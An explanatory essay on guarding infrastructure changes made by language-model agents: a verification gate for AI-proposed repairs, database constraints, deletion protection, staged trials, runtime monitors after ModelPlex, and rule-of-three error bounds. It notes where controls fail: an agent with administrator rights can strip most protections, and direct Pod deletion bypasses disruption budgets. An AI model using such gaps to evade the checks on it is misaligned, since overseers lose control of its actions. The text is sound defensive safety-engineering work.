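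Even the later version sometimes refused good repairs. In 20 repetitions of a 12-case test with a live language model, it allowed 60 of 80 justified repairs and refused the other 20 because the model had left out necessary evidence. When the researchers added a small program that filled in the missing steps, the gate allowed all 80. But one test case contained a deliberately wrong rule, and with the program on, the gate allowed that case's unsafe action in all 20 runs, up from none. The bad rule had had no effect before because the model hadn't completed the steps the unsafe action needed. For this reason, He and Yu leave the program off by default.

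For replica C, refusal costs only some extra rent, but delaying other actions can do more harm. On a real PostgreSQL cluster, promotions supervised by the gate and a live model took 57 to 67 seconds, compared with about 10 seconds for the cluster's own automatic failover. The two arrangements follow different policies, so the comparison is inexact, but customers can't write to the database during either delay.

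### Limits that the target enforces

A commit guard applies only to the request that carries it, while a limit stored in the target applies to every request, including one from an agent that never computed a preview. Databases have offered such limits for decades. A uniqueness constraint rejects a second record with the same ID, and a foreign key can reject the deletion of a customer who still has orders. The database checks the real data as it applies the change, so it enforces these limits even when the prediction is wrong.

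He and Yu built a limit of this kind for reservations from a shared pool. In their example, the pool holds 10 units, 3 are in use, and two agents each ask for 4, which would bring the total to 11. A single PostgreSQL transaction locks a shared record, adds up the reservations and rejects any request that would exceed the limit. When He and Yu sent competing requests to a real database, one succeeded and the other failed.

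The database also refused an ordinary agent account that tried to write to the table directly, but an administrator's account could still bypass the limit. Permissions are therefore one of the protections, and an agent with administrator rights can remove most of the others.

| Rule | Can the target enforce it? |
|---|---|
| Every order belongs to an existing customer | Yes, with a foreign key |
| Reservations never exceed the pool | Yes, if every writer goes through the same locked total |
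| The agent never deletes a database | Yes, by withholding that permission |
| Two healthy replicas exist in different zones | Only if the provider offers such a rule, and only for recorded health |
| Last night's backup can be restored | No; somebody has to try restoring it |
| Each invoice has the right amount | No, though a constraint can reject negative amounts |

Kubernetes can enforce something close to the replica rule through a PodDisruptionBudget, which sets the minimum number of copies that must stay available. When an engineer empties a machine for maintenance, Kubernetes blocks any eviction that would leave too few copies. But deleting a Pod directly bypasses the budget, and the budget doesn't account for zones or prevent disk failures.

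Deletion protection is simpler. Many cloud services let a customer mark a database so that the provider rejects requests to delete it until somebody removes the mark. Protecting only A and B wouldn't help, because the harmful request deletes C. If the company protects all three, a person has to lift the protection before each deletion. That gives the person another chance to investigate, but someone who relies on the same wrong health record will probably lift the protection.

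Broad limits also block useful work, such as deleting a replica to save money. A team can instead let the agent shut replicas down but not delete them, which keeps the data and still cuts some of the cost.

### Trying the change on a copy

A team can sometimes make the change on a copy and observe the result instead of predicting it. For a database, the team can restore a recent backup to a separate account, create three replicas, remove one and run the company's usual programs against the other two. This would reveal, for example, that a program stops working because its settings contain C's address. The copy costs money while it runs and contains customer data that needs the same protection as the original data.

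The copy wouldn't reproduce the fault in B, because its B is a new replica that works. It would also lack the nightly backup, which another team connected to the real C. A team can copy only what it knows about, so a copy often has the same omissions as the preview. It may also have less traffic, emptier disks and larger unused quotas than the live system.

Copies can also hide connections between machines. He and Yu ran their database cluster in six containers on one virtual machine. The containers behaved like separate servers when the researchers cut a network link or stopped one of them. But they all shared one operating system core, so the tests couldn't show what happens when separate physical machines fail. The researchers also recorded the databases' state only once a second, so they could have missed two primaries that existed together for less than a second.

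### Changing a small part first

A staged change uses the live system but limits the damage. If the company wants to change the same setting on 500 databases, it can change 10, watch them for a day and then continue. If the change harms 5% of the databases, a random trial of 10 has only a 40% chance of including a harmed one. A trial of 60 would include one about 95% of the time.

Some faults appear only at full scale. For example, the first ten new servers may fit within a quota that the eightieth exceeds. The trial should also include unusual databases, because an agent that starts with the smallest and least busy ones learns little about the largest.

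A team can remove a single replica in stages, even though it can't spread the removal across many databases. First, the company blocks programs from connecting to C while C still receives updates. The backup job then fails at 3 am, and its owners can complain while C still exists. If nothing had gone wrong, the company would have deleted C later.

This trial doesn't require a list of the programs that use C, but it may take a long time to expose them all. One night is enough for the backup job, but the monthly finance report might not run for another four weeks. The missing backup also has to trigger an alert, or nobody will notice it during the trial. The trial wouldn't reveal that B has stopped receiving updates unless somebody checks B.

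### Comparing the result with the prediction

After the change, a team can compare the observed state with the preview. Terraform lets users write postconditions, which are rules it tests on an object after creating it. When a team replaces B, a postcondition could require the new replica to be in a different zone from A. Like other late checks, it can stop the steps that depend on the new replica but doesn't undo the replacement.

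Running a second plan gives a broader comparison. If the change worked as described, the new plan should contain no further changes. HashiCorp's hosted service can also run comparisons automatically, once every 24 hours after the first, so an unwanted change made at a random time would go unchecked for 12 hours on average. The service makes these comparisons only if the last apply succeeded, so a team has to investigate a half-finished change itself.

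HashiCorp notes that these comparisons report only changes to attributes that the configuration sets. If a team relies on a provider's default for an important setting, it should write that value into the configuration, or a later change to it could go unreported. A second plan would probably also miss that B's replication had stopped.

Repeating a query to the same faulty source adds almost no information. Suppose the monitoring program has marked B as healthy, and the chance that B has nevertheless failed is 2%. If the program can't see stopped replication, it will give the same answer after the change whether B works or not, and the chance remains 2%. Now suppose the team uses an independent test that always recognises a working replica and wrongly passes a failed one 5% of the time. If B passes, the chance that it has failed becomes

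0.02 × 0.05 / (0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 1), or about 0.1%.

The best independent test for B closely matches what the company needs from it, such as reading an order a customer placed after the removal. A digital signature doesn't make a report independent or true. He and Yu point out that a signature shows where the report came from, and that a misconfigured sensor can sign a false one. A second language model that reads the same report doesn't help either.

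### Checking that the system still fits its model

A comparison after the last step may come too late. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes a way to make comparisons while a system is running. The method starts with a proof that a mathematical model of a computer-controlled machine is safe. Because the proof covers only the model, the method derives conditions that a program can test on the real machine. As long as these conditions hold, the proof applies to the machine's behavior.

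One example is a water tank that must not overflow. Let x be the current level, m the maximum and ε the longest time before the controller can adjust the flow again. The controller may choose an inflow of at most (m − x)/ε, because at that rate the level rises by no more than m − x before the next adjustment. If the tank holds 10 litres and contains 8, and ε is 4 seconds, the inflow can be at most 0.5 litres per second.

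ModelPlex produces three monitors.

| Monitor | Time of the test | Condition for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | Before the command takes effect | The chosen inflow is within the proven limit |
| Prediction monitor | Before the command takes effect | The tank can't overflow before the next adjustment, even if the real flow differs by a stated amount |
| Model monitor | After the next measurement | The new level matches the old level plus flow × time |

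If the real inflow can exceed the chosen one by 0.1 litres per second, the prediction monitor would require 8 + (f + 0.1) × 4 ≤ 10, which lowers the limit on f to 0.4 litres per second. The model monitor checks for errors that have already occurred. An inflow of 0.5 litres per second for two seconds should raise the level from 8 to 9 litres. If the sensor reads 9.4 litres, something is wrong, and the system switches to a safe fallback such as closing the inlet.

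Mitsch and Platzer's monitors test whether the system behaves as the model says, so they can react while the rule still holds. A simpler test of whether the level is below 10 litres fails only once the tank has overflowed, and an alarm for fewer than two healthy replicas likewise goes off only after the rule is broken.

The guarantee requires a limit on how far reality can depart from the model between measurements. Without one, the level could jump from 8 litres to 11 before the next reading. *ModelPlex* would still detect the departure at that reading, but the fallback could only reduce the damage. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose state the sensors can't fully observe.

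A failed monitor doesn't always mean danger. Platzer's *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes a proof that a bouncing ball never rises above its starting height. The model assumes that the ball loses no speed when it bounces. A real ball loses some, so the monitors fail, even though the ball bounces lower and obeys the rule. The failure shows that the proof no longer applies. Platzer also notes that relabeling the ball's model as a car would not make any car safer.

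A team can use the same approach for an infrastructure change with many steps. If an agent has to remove 50 old replicas from different databases, it can remove one at a time, compare each result with the prediction and stop at the first unexplained difference. This limits how many databases one wrong assumption can harm. It doesn't protect the first database, because a monitor can't stop a replica's deletion partway through.

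### Why a rollback may not undo the harm

The tank's safe fallback is to close a valve, which is easier than restoring a deleted replica. If the company discovers that B has stopped working, it can create a new C from A. But if A fails before the new copy is complete, the company loses everything written since its last usable backup.

Restoring the configuration also doesn't restore everything that depended on it. The new C may have a different address, so the nightly backup could keep failing even though the list of replicas looks the same as before. If the company restores a whole database from an older snapshot, it loses the orders customers placed after the snapshot.

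A rollback is also a change, so its preview can be wrong for the same reasons as the original change's preview. Teams should test a rollback before they need it, and keep the old object until they have compared the new state with the prediction. In the staged removal, C still exists, so restoring access to it takes one settings change.

### Estimating an error rate

If a team saves every comparison between preview and result, it can estimate how often its previews are wrong. Even if it finds no differences in 300 changes, the true error rate may be above zero, because a rare error might not show up in that many changes.

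If each change has a probability p of diverging, independently of the others, the chance of no divergence in n changes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

| Changes without a divergence | 95% upper bound on the rate |
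|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the true divergence rate were above 1%, the chance of seeing no divergences in 300 changes would be less than 5%. One divergence in 300 would raise the upper bound on the rate to about 1.6%.

The calculation counts only divergences that the comparison can detect. If the comparison detects one in four, 300 clean comparisons support a bound of about 4% instead of 1%. A team can measure the detection rate by creating divergences in a test system and counting how many the comparison reports.

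He and Yu recorded no broken safety rules in 465 runs with live language models that met their assumptions. If those runs were independent, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 0.6% on the rate of broken rules. But the runs consist of 31 incidents, each repeated 15 times, and the researchers warn against treating repetitions as separate scenarios. Counting each incident once gives a bound of about 9%. Even that bound assumes the incidents are a random sample of real ones, but the researchers wrote them.

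The past changes must also be comparable to the new one. Three hundred correct previews of tag edits show that the tool predicts tag edits well, but they don't test whether it accounts for what else reads from a replica, how the provider chooses a zone or the possibility that a health mark is wrong. A new provider version or a move to another cloud can also make old results less relevant, even if the type of change stays the same.

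Mixing common and rare changes hides this problem. If 297 of the 300 changes edited tags and three removed replicas, the overall bound is still 1%, but the bound for removals alone is 63%.
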